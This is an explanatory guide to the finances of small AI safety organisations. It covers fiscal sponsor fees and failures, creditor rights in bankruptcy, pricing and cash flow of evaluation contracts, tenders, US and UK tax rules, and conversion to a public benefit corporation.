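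Rethink Priorities charges the highest fees and offers the widest range of services. Besides payroll and accounts, its team runs hiring rounds, applies for work visas, plans events and reviews grant applications. By the end of 2025 it had brought 114 people into its hosted projects, 42 of whom it had recruited itself, according to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*. It had also received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, or one for every 13. This isn't a true acceptance rate, because some of the other 180 probably went elsewhere or never got funding, but a new group cannot count on getting a place.

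It is harder to tell whether Ashgro and SparkWell have room for new projects. Both are on the *Founder Toolkit*, a list for people starting AI safety organisations, but a listed host can still be full. Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026), who made the list, say in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* that they put substantial effort into keeping it accurate. The list also includes Beacon, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (mainly for groups at universities) and the Players Philanthropy Fund, a general sponsor with more than 600 projects.

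Some funders won't consider an individual without a sponsor, and a sponsor may not want a project without a likely funder, so a new project can struggle to secure either. Sponsorship also takes time to arrange, and a group that starts looking only after a funder announces a deadline will often be too late. Tides, a large general sponsor, takes about six weeks to decide on an application and about another month to start the project.

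### What the fee does to a restricted grant

Funder B allows $27,273 of its $300,000 grant for indirect costs. The sponsor charges 7% of the full grant, or $21,000, which leaves about $6,000 for the director, the rent and the rest of the core budget.

A limit of 10% of direct costs equals about 9.1% of the whole grant, so a sponsor fee above 9.1% of revenue exceeds the entire allowance. At 14%, the fee would exceed it by nearly $15,000. The organisation would have to pay the difference from funder A's general support or persuade funder B to count some of the sponsor's work as a direct cost.

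The "fee" in Model A is legally an internal charge, because the sponsor is moving money between two of its own funds. Part of it pays for services the project clearly uses, such as running its researchers' payroll or managing its computing contract, so there is a reasonable case for listing these separately in a budget. A funder that would reject a line called "sponsor's fee" may accept them, provided that the sponsor doesn't charge for them twice.

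Projects should also check what the percentage applies to, because some sponsors charge on all revenue and others only on donations. For the example organisation, a 7% fee is $84,000 a year on all revenue but $63,000 on grants alone. A fee on revenue may also be due in full when a grant arrives. For a $600,000 grant received in January, the organisation would owe $42,000 that month, compared with $3,500 a month if the sponsor charges on spending. The total is the same once the organisation has spent the grant, but in a tight year paying the fee gradually could help to cover a payroll.

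A 7% fee is low compared with the 10–15% that Model A sponsors usually charge. Specialised hosts may charge less because their projects are simpler, but they may also be undercharging or relying on grants of their own. SparkWell, for example, has received a grant from EA Funds in addition to its fees. A low fee benefits a project only if the sponsor can still afford competent accountants.

### Why some funders avoid sponsored projects

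Sponsorship opens some doors and closes others. Zettas, Ely and Andersson (2026), in *Considering Barriers to Funding Fiscal Sponsorship*, interviewed 68 leaders of sponsors and sponsored projects about their dealings with funders. The leaders reported several obstacles:

- Funders often saw sponsored projects as less legitimate than independent charities.
- They misunderstood what the sponsor does.
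- They resisted paying the sponsor's costs when the budget called them fees.
- Their eligibility rules didn't fit. All of a sponsor's Model A projects share one tax number, and the sponsor may be in a different region from the project.

Research groups at the same host share its tax number, so if a funder accepts only one application per organisation, two unrelated groups may have to compete for the right to apply.

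The interviewees all had an interest in easier funding, and the study did not focus on AI safety. There is some support from funders, though. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Sponsorships Could Cut Waste in Charity World* reports on an older, small set of interviews with 12 foundation representatives. Jill Blair, whose firm conducted them, said that most private foundations didn't really understand sponsorship and were wary of it.

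Funders that specialise in AI safety are probably much less wary. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations, for example, include several projects at Ashgro. The obstacles matter more to a director who follows the usual advice to find donors outside the field.

### The argument over shared legal entities

Critics of large hosts argue that sharing a legal entity makes everyone in it more cautious and less frank. The legal part of this argument is sound, because if one Model A project breaks the law, the sponsor has generally broken it too, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship in Challenging Times* explains. Suppose each of 15 projects has a 2% chance of serious legal trouble in a given year. The sponsor then faces a 26% chance that at least one of them gets into trouble, compared with 2% for an independent group. A careful sponsor will therefore refuse some risks that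 an independent group would take.

Reputational damage spreads in the same way. A journalist who writes about one project may name the sponsor, and the sponsor's other projects then have to explain themselves to their donors. Even when everyone would accept a risk, someone has to ask them all first, so people give up on small things, such as a frank blog post, because getting permission takes longer than writing it.

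The critics' main example is Effective Ventures, which hosted 80,000 Hours, Longview, EA Funds, BlueDot Impact and Giving What We Can, among others. After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures' board told Giving What We Can to stop a campaign for donation pledges. Luke Freeman, Giving What We Can's executive director, said that the board had made a conservative rule and had no time to review exceptions. Someone at Effective Ventures also refused to let the leader of another hosted project comment publicly on a controversial subject. The leader later wasn't sure that the refusal was wrong, since the comments had perhaps been motivated by anger, and thought Effective Ventures might have agreed if the leader hadn't given up so quickly.

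These cases show that a host can silence its projects in a crisis. Doing so may have been reasonable, because a charity that faces legal claims has good reasons to watch what its staff publish. Some of the critics' opponents also think that the field needed more supervision after FTX. Few sponsors host as many large organisations as Effective Ventures did, so these cases may not be typical.

The usual defence of fiscal sponsorship is that it saves researchers time. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, credits Rethink Priorities with freeing "hundreds of hours" of work. Apollo Research's chief operating officer says that having a host let Apollo launch far more quickly than it could have alone. The front page of Ashgro's site, *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, carries similar praise from the research group Timaeus. Sponsors choose which testimonials to publish, so these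 don't show how often hosting goes badly.

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small research organisation, provides better evidence because it had a choice. It had already set itself up independently, but its founder didn't want to hire and manage operations staff, so it moved to Rethink Priorities. The founder also reported seeing none of the restrictions that people complained about at Effective Ventures. That is reassuring about ordinary years, but according to one critic, Effective Ventures had also approved nearly everything until the crisis, so a calm period at another host is weak evidence of how that host would behave in a crisis.

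A sponsor can reduce some of the shared risk with a newer form, Model L, which puts each project into its own limited liability company owned solely by the sponsor. This may protect the other projects from one project's debts, but not from bad publicity. For a group of eight that publishes technical papers, sponsorship probably saves enough time to justify the lost freedom. It is less attractive if the group lobbies or campaigns, because a 501(c)(3) charity can't support election candidates and can do only a limited amount of lobbying. The lobbying limit applies to the sponsor as a whole, so its Model A projects share it.

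A bill in Congress may make sponsors even more cautious. The Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act would require sponsors to report details of many of their projects to the IRS, and would tax sponsors that fail to exercise proper control (Adler & Colvin, *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress*, 2026). A House committee approved the bill 23 to 15 in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Lloyd Smucker. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

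### Leaving a sponsor

Some projects never leave their sponsor. In *Setting the record straight* (2026), Lara and Hoffman, who both run large general sponsors, mention projects that have stayed for more than ten years. Others outgrow their sponsor, as Apollo Research and Epoch AI outgrew Rethink Priorities.

The fee gives a growing organisation a reason to leave its host. Suppose the example organisation, on its own, would need a full-time operations manager at $120,000 and another $40,000 a year for audits, insurance, payroll software and lawyers. The total of $160,000 is nearly twice the $84,000 it now pays, so it saves money by staying. At a 7% fee, the two costs are equal when income reaches about $2.3 million. At 14%, they are equal at about $1.1 million, slightly below the organisation's present income, although a host that charges 14% may also handle its recruitment.

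Before it can leave its sponsor, the organisation has to register a new legal entity, appoint a board and apply for charitable status. It also has to consider whether it would be a public charity or a private foundation. The IRS distinguishes the two partly by how broad their support is, and it regulates foundations much more heavily. By Colvin's rule of thumb, a group with fewer than five private funders would fail this test on its own, while one with government funding or sizeable income from related services could probably pass. The example organisation has two grant funders, so its status might depend on keeping its contract. If it became a private foundation, it would again be unable to get money from some of the donors that require a public charity.

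Staff then need new employment contracts and health insurance, and the new employer must sponsor anyone on a work visa before they change jobs. Customers must agree to transfer their contracts, and funders may have to approve the transfer of unspent grants. The sponsor has to hand over the code, data, website and name. If approval takes six to ten months, the organisation pays another $42,000 to $70,000 in fees while it waits. It will also want its new operations manager to start before the old payroll stops.

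Moving a project to another charity goes more smoothly if the sponsorship agreement covered the move from the start. Chiodini, in *The importance of having a real fiscal sponsorship agreement*, recommends terms on notice, the choice of a successor charity and the ownership of intellectual property. Without a written agreement, the sponsor decides how much help to give and can end the arrangement abruptly. Even with one, the sponsor normally keeps the right to approve the charity that takes over the project. Until the transfer is complete, the example organisation's $300,000 reserve legally belongs to the sponsor, which is a serious problem if the sponsor runs out of money.

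## When a fiscal sponsor fails or closes

A project can lose money it has already raised if its sponsor runs out of cash. This risk is greatest under Model A, in which the project is legally part of the sponsor and has no bank account of its own. Sponsors seldom fail, and no AI safety group appears among the affected projects in press coverage of the failures described here. Most of those projects ran parks, youth programmes or political campaigns, but an AI safety project at a Model A sponsor depends on its sponsor's bank balance in the same way.

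### How the money disappears

The simplest way for a sponsor to fail is to spend its projects' money on its own costs. Suppose a sponsor holds $5 million for its projects in one bank account, and its fees fall $500,000 a year short of its overhead. After three years its books still show $5 million in project balances, but the bank account holds $3.5 million. Every payment still clears, because new grants keep arriving and the projects never withdraw everything at once. If half the projects then get worried and withdraw their full $2.5 million, the other half are left with $1 million, or 40 cents for each dollar on their statements.

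A sponsor can also let some projects spend other projects' money. The Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia did this for years, according to Thaddeus Squire, whose organisation, Social Impact Commons, reviewed its books. Projects that had run out of money could still cash cheques, and nobody recorded whose money had covered the cheques (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Philly nonprofit lost $426,000 meant for small neighborhood organizations*).

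Late government payments make both problems worse. Many public grants reimburse costs only after the project has spent the money, so the sponsor has to pay them first. In WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*, the Federation's chief executive, Demir Moore, gave this as one reason for its collapse. If ten projects were each waiting for $100,000, as the example organisation would be with a grant from UK AISI's Challenge Fund, their sponsor would need $1 million of its own to cover the gap. If it didn't have that much, it would be tempted to use the balances of projects that were paid in advance.

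### Four sponsors that failed

| Sponsor | Stopped operating | Projects | Reported loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Humanities Center, California | January 2012 | More than 200 | $890,000 at 45 projects; perhaps $1.5 million in all | Little prospect of any in 2012 |
| ZeroDivide, San Francisco | 2016 | Two main programmes | $606,000 | $326,008 in damages, agreed in 2022 |
| San Francisco Parks Alliance | June 2025 | 80 to 90 | At least $3.8 million of restricted money; community groups put their share at $1.7 million | Local donors raised millions for the groups |
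| Federation of Neighborhood Centers, Philadelphia | December 2025 (sponsorship programme) | 104 | $426,081 at 24 active groups | Relief fund planned, with no date |

On 15 December 2011, the International Humanities Center, a fiscal sponsor, told some of its projects that it had a large deficit. A month later it told them it would close. One project director reported hearing that the center had $10,000 left against obligations of $1 million or more. The Afghan Women's Mission alone lost about $405,000, and Peaceful Uprising, an environmental group, went from four paid staff to none. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) also reported an allegation that an employee had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars in an investment scam. The projects could not establish how much they had lost, because most of their figures came from the center.

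As early as 2017, a new manager at the Parks Alliance found informal loans to projects, signs that the Alliance had mixed the projects' money with its own, and more than $400,000 of receipts that nobody had sent to the city for reimbursement. She told KQED that her superiors had not taken her concerns seriously (*How a Trusted SF Nonprofit Unraveled and Took Millions With It*, 2025). By May 2025 the Alliance had $1.6 million in assets and $4.6 million in obligations. It was also the legal employer of the paid workers at a few of the community groups, and it laid them off in June (KQED's *Ex-Leaders of Parks Alliance to Testify on Misuse of Millions*).

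The Federation's income grew from $774,000 in 2019 to $4.76 million in 2023, and its bookkeeping did not keep up. Moore became chief executive on 26 August 2025 and froze outgoing payments. The next day, the staff of Lil' Filmmakers, a youth charity that supposedly had $170,000 in its account, did not get paid (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A nonprofit thought it had $170,000 in the bank*). Ones Up, a careers programme with a budget of roughly $800,000, closed permanently. Social Impact Commons later found that 34 of the 104 projects had moved or become independent, 39 had closed or were defunct, and 31 had yet to move. The $426,081 covers only active groups, while a campaign by former clients counts 62 organisations and $719,812.

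Between 2014 and 2016, the fiscal sponsor ZeroDivide spent restricted grants on salaries and programmes they were not meant for, according to the California attorney general. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Stipulated Judgment Against Fiscal Sponsor for Misspending Donations* (2022) reproduces the settlement terms. The damages equal 54% of the missing money and came six years after ZeroDivide closed.

Flipcause, an Oakland company, was a fundraising platform, not a fiscal sponsor. It collected online donations for small nonprofits and was slow to hand them over. In November 2025 the California attorney general ordered it to stop operating, citing about $500,000 in delayed donations (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Warns Fundraising Platform Flipcause to Immediately Stop Its Operations*, 2025). Nonprofits across the country told Oakland Voices that more than $2 million had been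 delayed (*Did Flipcause comply with California attorney general's order?*, 2025). Flipcause later went bankrupt. Some of the Federation's projects had also used it and lost another $84,489, so a project can lose donations before they even reach its sponsor.

The most useful help for victims has come from new donations. San Francisco's philanthropists replaced the money that the Parks Alliance had spent, and did so much faster than any court could have. Squire doubted that Philadelphia, which has fewer rich donors, could do the same. AI safety is probably more like San Francisco. A loss of $300,000 is tiny beside the field's yearly giving, and a funder that liked the example organisation might well cover it. The main danger is that the team breaks up before that happens.

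### Where a project stands among the creditors

A Model A project is usually not a creditor, because a sponsor can't owe money to a part of itself. Adler & Colvin's *Doing Right by the Projects* (2012) explains that each restricted fund "belongs to the sponsor, not the project". The state attorney general can enforce the sponsor's duty to spend the fund on the project's charitable purposes. The project's best protection is therefore to argue that its money was never available to the sponsor's creditors.

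American bankruptcy law leaves room for this argument. Section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code defines the "property of the estate", from which creditors are paid. It excludes property that the bankrupt organisation holds only in legal title, for someone else's benefit. *The Charity in Bankruptcy and Ghosts of Donors Past, Present, and Future* (Brody, 2005) gives the general rule that a charity's assets go to its creditors, but notes that courts try to identify restricted gifts that creditors cannot take.

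Much depends on the bank accounts. Hernandez, Kallick and Dodd (2013), in *Assets Held by Charitable Organizations Are Safe From Claims of Creditors*, compare two bankruptcies of Catholic dioceses that had pooled their parishes' investments:

- **Wilmington.** The pool held about $120 million, of which some $75 million came from parishes and other bodies. The court accepted that the diocese held their money in trust. But most deposits and withdrawals had passed through the diocese's operating account, and the parishes couldn't trace their money through it. They lost their claim to it, even though the diocese had kept meticulous records. One parish kept its money because it had a written trust agreement and had paid straight into the pool.
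- **Milwaukee.** The diocese kept the pool in a separate account, which never had a shortfall. The court refused to let creditors pursue more than $35 million that had gone back to the parishes or into a new trust.

A third case, Parkview Hospital, is more encouraging for projects with messy records. The court protected a research and training fund despite poor accounts and no formal trust, because donors had clearly meant the money for that purpose. In Winsted Memorial Hospital's bankruptcy, however, the court allowed some charitable gifts to go towards the hospital's old debts. None of these cases involved a fiscal sponsor, so they are only a guide to how a court would treat one. Even with a perfect legal claim, a project would recover little if the sponsor had already spent the money.

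A general support grant is still restricted from the sponsor's point of view, even though the example organisation may spend it on anything, because donors gave it for that project's purposes (Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship and Donor Intent* treats gifts to Model A projects this way). Contract income is probably less safe from the sponsor's creditors, because a customer that pays for a model evaluation has bought a service and hasn't restricted the money to a charitable purpose. If the organisation built its reserve from contract surpluses, the creditors would have a better claim to it than to funder B's grant.

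The researchers have a separate claim for unpaid wages, because the sponsor employs them. Section 507 of the Bankruptcy Code puts these wages ahead of ordinary debts, up to $17,150 per person for work in the 180 days before the filing. If each researcher at the example organisation earns $10,000 a month, the limit covers about seven weeks of pay.

A failed sponsor may also avoid bankruptcy court. The Parks Alliance used an assignment for the benefit of creditors, in which an outside firm sells the remaining assets and pays claims. California courts don't administer this process. A lawyer who handles such cases told The Potrero View that the city had no right to be repaid before neighbourhood groups, except for unpaid taxes. The groups had to file their claims by 1 December 2025 or risk losing them.

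### A freeze at the example organisation

Suppose the example organisation's sponsor freezes payments on 1 September. Funders A and B paid their full yearly grants in January, and the contract brings in $25,000 a month. The sponsor's website shows the $300,000 reserve and another $300,000 of unspent grants. Counting the contract's last four payments, the organisation has seven months of runway on paper, but it can't meet the September payroll.

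The director should first ask the customer to hold its next payment, which would otherwise go into the frozen account. An emergency grant would go there too, because the organisation has no other account. Manifund can pay individuals within a week, so a regrantor could perhaps support the researchers for a month with $10,000 each. Lil' Filmmakers had no such funder and launched a public appeal for $50,000.

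Moving to a new host would take longer. If it took about ten weeks, as it usually does at Tides, the organisation would need some $230,000 before it had a working payroll again. Anyone on an H-1B, the usual American work visa for researchers, generally has only 60 days after losing a job to find another employer or leave the country. If the sponsor laid off its staff in a hurry, the group could lose a researcher it had the money to keep.

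Advance payment, normally an advantage, increases the loss here. If A and B had paid quarterly, the sponsor would hold $375,000 on 1 September instead of $600,000, and the funders could send October's payment to the new host.

### Orderly closures

Some sponsors close while they are still solvent, and their projects keep their money but have to find a new sponsor by a deadline. Open Collective Foundation, which hosted more than 600 mostly small community projects, announced in late February 2024 that it would dissolve at the end of the year. It gave projects until the end of September to spend or move their balances, but it stopped accepting donations in mid-March. A project that took ten weeks from the announcement to join another sponsor could not have received grants for about two months.

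Effective Ventures, the former host of 80,000 Hours and several other groups, is the most relevant case for AI safety. Its American and British charities had received money from FTX, so all its projects shared the risk of a claim from the bankruptcy estate. In December 2023 the two charities agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Effective Ventures also decided to stop hosting projects, which then had to set up their own charities or join others. Giving What We Can left in 2024 and 80,000 Hours in 2025. Both were well-known and had operations staff and loyal funders. An eight-person group would have found the move harder and might not have had a year to complete it.

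The Meridian Institute administered the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists. It announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since then (Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*). The Forum named new grantees that December, so the closure did not end the grants. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down, but most of the fund's money had already been distributed. The closure moved management of the fund from an outside institute to the Forum, whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

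### Checks that would have given warning

| Check | Warning sign | Failures it would probably have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts and tax filings | Negative unrestricted net assets, repeated losses, no audit | International Humanities Center, at least a year ahead; Parks Alliance, several years ahead |
| Segregated funds | Project money in the operating account, or projects that can overdraw | All four sponsors, if they had answered truthfully |
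| Payment times | Bills or payroll later than they used to be | International Humanities Center, seven months ahead; Federation, five months; Parks Alliance, about a year |
| Exit clauses | No notice period, or no deadline for moving the balance | None, but a good clause lets a project act on the other warnings |

American charities publish a balance sheet every year in their tax return, Form 990. Adler & Colvin suggest checking whether unrestricted net assets are negative and whether total assets are smaller than the money held for projects. If both are true, the sponsor may have spent project money. At the end of 2009, the International Humanities Center had about $1.55 million in restricted assets but $456,000 in cash, savings and short-term investments, or 29 cents for each restricted dollar. Its unrestricted net assets had gone negative in 2008. Even if the return took almost two years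 to appear, the projects would have had a year to leave.

The center also seems to have had no outside audit before 2008, although California requires one when revenue exceeds $2 million and the center's revenue passed that level in 2006. The city reviewed the Parks Alliance's tax returns, which showed five years of losses.

A project can check whether its funds are segregated by asking which bank account holds them and whether any other money passes through it. In April 2025 San Francisco's parks director complained to the Parks Alliance's board of "restricted funds not held in restricted accounts", according to minutes quoted by Mission Local (2025). The Parks Alliance collapsed two months later, but the groups it sponsored could have asked about their funds years earlier. A project should also check whether its balance includes money that the sponsor's general fund owes it, which Adler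 & Colvin call a danger sign.

Slow payment can be a warning sign, and a project can spot it from its own records without accounting knowledge. The International Humanities Center used to pay one client, a research station in Panama, on the day it asked, but from May 2011 payments took two or three weeks or more. The Federation missed Lil' Filmmakers' rent in March 2025. City staff knew in June 2024 that the Parks Alliance was failing to pay its bills (48 Hills' *Rec-Park director knew well in advance of major nonprofit problems* (2025)). One Flipcause customer noticed late and incomplete payments for two years and changed platforms in time to limit its loss to $11,864 (Noozhawk).

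Late payments can also have innocent causes, so people explained them away. The research station heard that the only person who could send money was on holiday. Lil' Filmmakers assumed the missed rent was a one-off, and San Francisco's parks department believed the Alliance had an administrative problem. A late payment is a good reason to ask for a current balance sheet and a bank statement. If the sponsor won't provide them, the project should start looking for another host.

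Projects that left early generally did well. Carolina Green Space moved from the Parks Alliance to a cheaper sponsor in 2023 and lost nothing. Philly Bridge & Jawn, a cooking programme for teenagers, ended its contract with the Federation in January 2025 and got all its money back, but not until May. During a wait like that, the example organisation would spend $400,000 on running costs, more than its whole reserve. Squire thought some of the projects still at the Federation might have contracts that kept them there. An exit clause should therefore set a deadline for the sponsor to transfer the money, as well as the notice the project has to give.

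## Income from contracts: prices, cash flow and staff time

When grants are paid in advance, an organisation can lose unspent money if its fiscal sponsor fails. Contract customers usually pay after the work is done, so the organisation has to cover salaries until then. But it can charge the full cost of the work and spend any surplus as it likes.

### What small organisations sell

AI companies buy tests of their models, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and several jobs for OpenAI, including FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch also advises customers that don't build AI, such as the investment firm Bridgewater. It doesn't publish what they pay.

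Contract research can serve both the customer and the public. When ARIA commissioned research on trends in computing power, Epoch wrote a short private report for ARIA and published the data, according to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025).

Governments buy tests too, and commission studies. The British government publishes the value of its contracts, so UK AISI's purchases are the best guide to prices. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), awards the contracts:

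- In January 2024 it bought biology evaluations from FutureHouse for £235,084, recorded in DSIT's *235084* (2024). It also bought research from Gryphon Scientific for £267,618, recorded in DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024).
- It paid a company called Smarter Society £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025, according to DSIT (2025). Much of that was probably for Smarter Society to pass on to evaluators.
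- DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) covers a £720,000 contract to deliver the International AI Safety Report.
- In July 2025 Rethink Priorities UK won a £5 million contract for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives the first estimate as £2.5 million.
- In October 2025 SaferAI, a small group in Paris, received £63,543 to review UK AISI's own methods of risk assessment, according to DSIT's *Justification* (2025).

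DSIT gave FutureHouse, Gryphon and SaferAI their contracts without competition because it had concluded that nobody else could do the work. A small group with a rare skill can therefore win a contract without bidding. But the largest of these three contracts would fund the example organisation for only three or four months.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act on makers of general-purpose models, is also hiring contractors. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) describes a €9 million tender in six lots. FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors. The consortium will run workshops, test models and brief officials over three years. The European Commission's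 *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* also asks for new evaluation tools that only the Commission can access.

Six equal lots would be worth €1.5 million each, or €500,000 a year, though the Commission may have divided the money unequally. If the six organisations split one such lot equally, each would get about €83,000 a year, which is unlikely to cover one researcher. The contract may still help them win others. SecureBio (2026) calls it the group's second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

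Donors also pay for some of this government work. FAR.AI is a subcontractor on the EU lot on harmful manipulation, and Founders Pledge gave it $500,000 to develop evaluations for that consortium. Founders Pledge explained that the AI Office lacked capacity and that the nonprofits helping it needed money before the August deadline. Evidently, a public contract can be too small, or pay too late, to cover the work the public body needs.

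### Contract income in filed accounts

American charities report income from services separately from donations. The 2024 figures for FAR.AI come from Siviq, a website that republishes tax filings. Those for Epoch come from Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, and those for METR come from ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

| Organisation | Total income | Income from services | Share |
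|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $24.3 million | $429,091 | 1.8% |
| METR | $13.6 million | $0 | 0% |
| Epoch AI's new US charity | $180,010 | $100,000 | 56% |

FAR.AI also runs a coworking space in Berkeley, so some of its $429,091 may be desk fees. METR works with AI developers on evaluations and incident investigations, but almost all of its income came from donations. Epoch's filing covers only a small part of its operations, since Coefficient alone gave Epoch $4.1 million in April 2024. The two complete sets of accounts suggest that even groups with close ties to AI companies earned very little from contracts that year. Contract income may have grown since.

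### Setting a price

A researcher works about 220 days a year but can't charge customers for all of them. Bids, training, gaps between contracts and the organisation's own research take up the rest. If customers pay for 132 days, or 60%, a researcher who costs $150,000 a year must bring in:

$150,000 ÷ 132 = $1,136 a day

This is the break-even price only if the $150,000 is the full cost, which at the example organisation means $112,500 of direct costs plus a third of that, $37,500, for core operations. A director who forgot core operations would quote $852 a day and lose $284 on every day sold.

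| Billable time | Days sold | Break-even price | Days left over | Result at $1,136 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 176 | $852 | 44 | $50,000 surplus |
| 60% | 132 | $1,136 | 88 | $0 |
| 40% | 88 | $1,705 | 132 | $50,000 loss |

The example organisation's $300,000 contract pays for 264 days at $1,136 a day, which is the billable time of two researchers. If the customer cut the order by a third, the billable share of their time would fall from 60% to 40% and the organisation would lose $100,000 a year. It could raise its daily price to $1,705 only for the next customer.

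When a grant already pays for part of a researcher's time, a director may want to charge clients less. If a grant covered the 88 unbilled days, the organisation could break even at $682 a day, but the donor would then be paying for the bids, training and idle weeks that make the contract possible. Epoch AI and FAR.AI try to avoid this. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and uses its profits mainly to subsidise public research. According to *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where practical and offers discounts to nonprofits and public bodies.

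If the example organisation charged $2,000 a day, which is above its break-even price, the same 264 days would bring in $528,000. After $225,000 of research costs, it would have $303,000 left, enough to cover its entire core budget. However, customers might not pay that much, especially to a group with no record of delivering on time.

FAR.AI also limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its revenue, to protect its independence. It can do this because nearly all its money comes from grants and donations. Under the same limit, the example organisation could earn $120,000 a year from these developers, or 60 days of work at $2,000 a day.

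### When the customer pays 90 days late

A profitable contract can still leave an organisation short of cash. Suppose the example organisation sends an invoice at the end of each month and the customer pays 90 days later. The money for January arrives at the end of April, by which time the organisation has spent $100,000 on the work. The next table shows how different terms affect a one-year, $300,000 contract.

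| Payment terms | Most the organisation is out of pocket | Reserve left |
|---|---|---|
| Each quarter in advance | $0 | $300,000 |
| Monthly invoices, paid after 30 days | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Monthly invoices, paid after 90 days | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Quarterly invoices, paid after 90 days | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| One invoice at the end, paid after 90 days | $300,000 | $0 |

The delay ties up cash that the organisation may need for something else. If funder A also left, the remaining $200,000 would last four months instead of six. A second contract on the same terms would tie up another $100,000, so an organisation could win more work than it can afford to start.

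Borrowing would solve the problem cheaply. Borrowing $100,000 at 10% interest costs $10,000 a year, which adds $38 to the price of each day. But a small research group has little to offer a bank as security, and a Model A project can't borrow in its own name. It can't use funder B's restricted grant to cover the gap either. Subcontractors may wait longest for payment, because the lead contractor may not pay them until the customer has paid.

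### Staff, tenders and lost research time

Contracts are most dangerous when an organisation hires for them. Suppose the example organisation hired two researchers for its contract, and the customer could leave with a month's notice. If it did, the organisation would have to keep paying $25,000 a month for the two researchers until it found them other work or let them go. It couldn't use Funder B's grant to pay them unless they moved to B's project, which might be difficult if they had spent the year learning one customer's systems.

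Tenders also take up staff time. DSIT received 18 bids for its £5 million contract, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms, and chose one. If each bid took 20 working days at $682 a day, it would cost about $13,600, and a group that won one tender in 18 would spend about $245,000 on bids for each win. This might be reasonable for a contract worth millions, but it would use up most of a $300,000 one. Good groups have better odds than one in 18 and can reuse parts of old bids.

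Quality counted for 70% of the marks in that tender and price for only 20%, which should help a small group of experts. But the winner was an arm of Rethink Priorities, which already had staff for payroll, recruitment and grant applications.

A bidder may also have to keep staff available while the customer decides. MLex reported the EU tender on 2 May 2025, and BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) gives a deadline of 25 August. *From Discovery to Deployment*, FAR.AI's newsletter for the last quarter of 2025, reported that its bid had succeeded. If the example organisation kept two researchers available for four months after such a deadline, it would spend $100,000 with no certainty of winning.

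Contracts take staff time away from research even when everything goes well. The example contract leaves its two researchers a combined 176 days for bids, training and their own work. If the price is fixed and the job takes 25% longer than planned, the overrun uses 66 of those days and the customer pays nothing extra. The accounts would show no loss, but a paper might come out a year late or not at all.

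### Tax and charity law

American charities may sell services, but they owe 21% federal tax on profits from any business that they carry on regularly and that isn't substantially related to their charitable purpose. If the example organisation earned a surplus of $228,000 by charging $2,000 a day, and the IRS treated the work as unrelated, the tax would be about $48,000, which the organisation could afford. The larger danger is losing its tax exemption, which the IRS could revoke if unrelated business became a substantial part of its activities. For a Model A project, the exemption at risk is the sponsor's.

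Section 512 of the tax code excludes some research income from unrelated business income tax. One exclusion covers research for American federal, state and local government, but not contracts with UK AISI or the EU. Another covers research income at organisations that mainly do fundamental research and make the results freely available. Treasury regulations don't treat ordinary product testing as scientific research, however. A new evaluation method that a group publishes would probably count as research, while a routine test under a confidentiality agreement is harder to defend as such.

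FAR.AI reported all its earned revenue for 2024 as related to its charitable purpose. Its policy allows confidentiality agreements and lets customers own what they pay for, but FAR.AI keeps the right to publish non-confidential insights and has turned down contracts that would restrict this. Publication rights can therefore matter for tax purposes as well as to other researchers.

British charities generally pay no tax on profits from trade that directly serves their charitable purposes, if they spend the profits on those purposes. For other trade, the exemption covers at most £80,000 of sales a year. A charity that expects to sell more usually sets up a trading subsidiary, a company it owns. The subsidiary signs the contracts and donates its profits to the charity, so it pays little or no corporation tax.

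If the subsidiary donates all its profits to the charity, it keeps nothing to cover its costs when a customer pays late. The charity may lend it money only if the loan makes sense as an investment. The subsidiary must also pay properly for its use of the charity's staff and office, because otherwise the charity's donors would be subsidising the subsidiary's customers.

### Becoming a company

Some groups have decided that a charity is the wrong legal form for selling services. One alternative is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against the interests of shareholders. A PBC can sell shares to investors, but donors can't deduct gifts to it and many foundations won't fund it.

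Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. Demand for its evaluations was growing quickly, and Apollo thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It also wanted to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, and the other investors included Macroscopic, which also makes AI safety grants.

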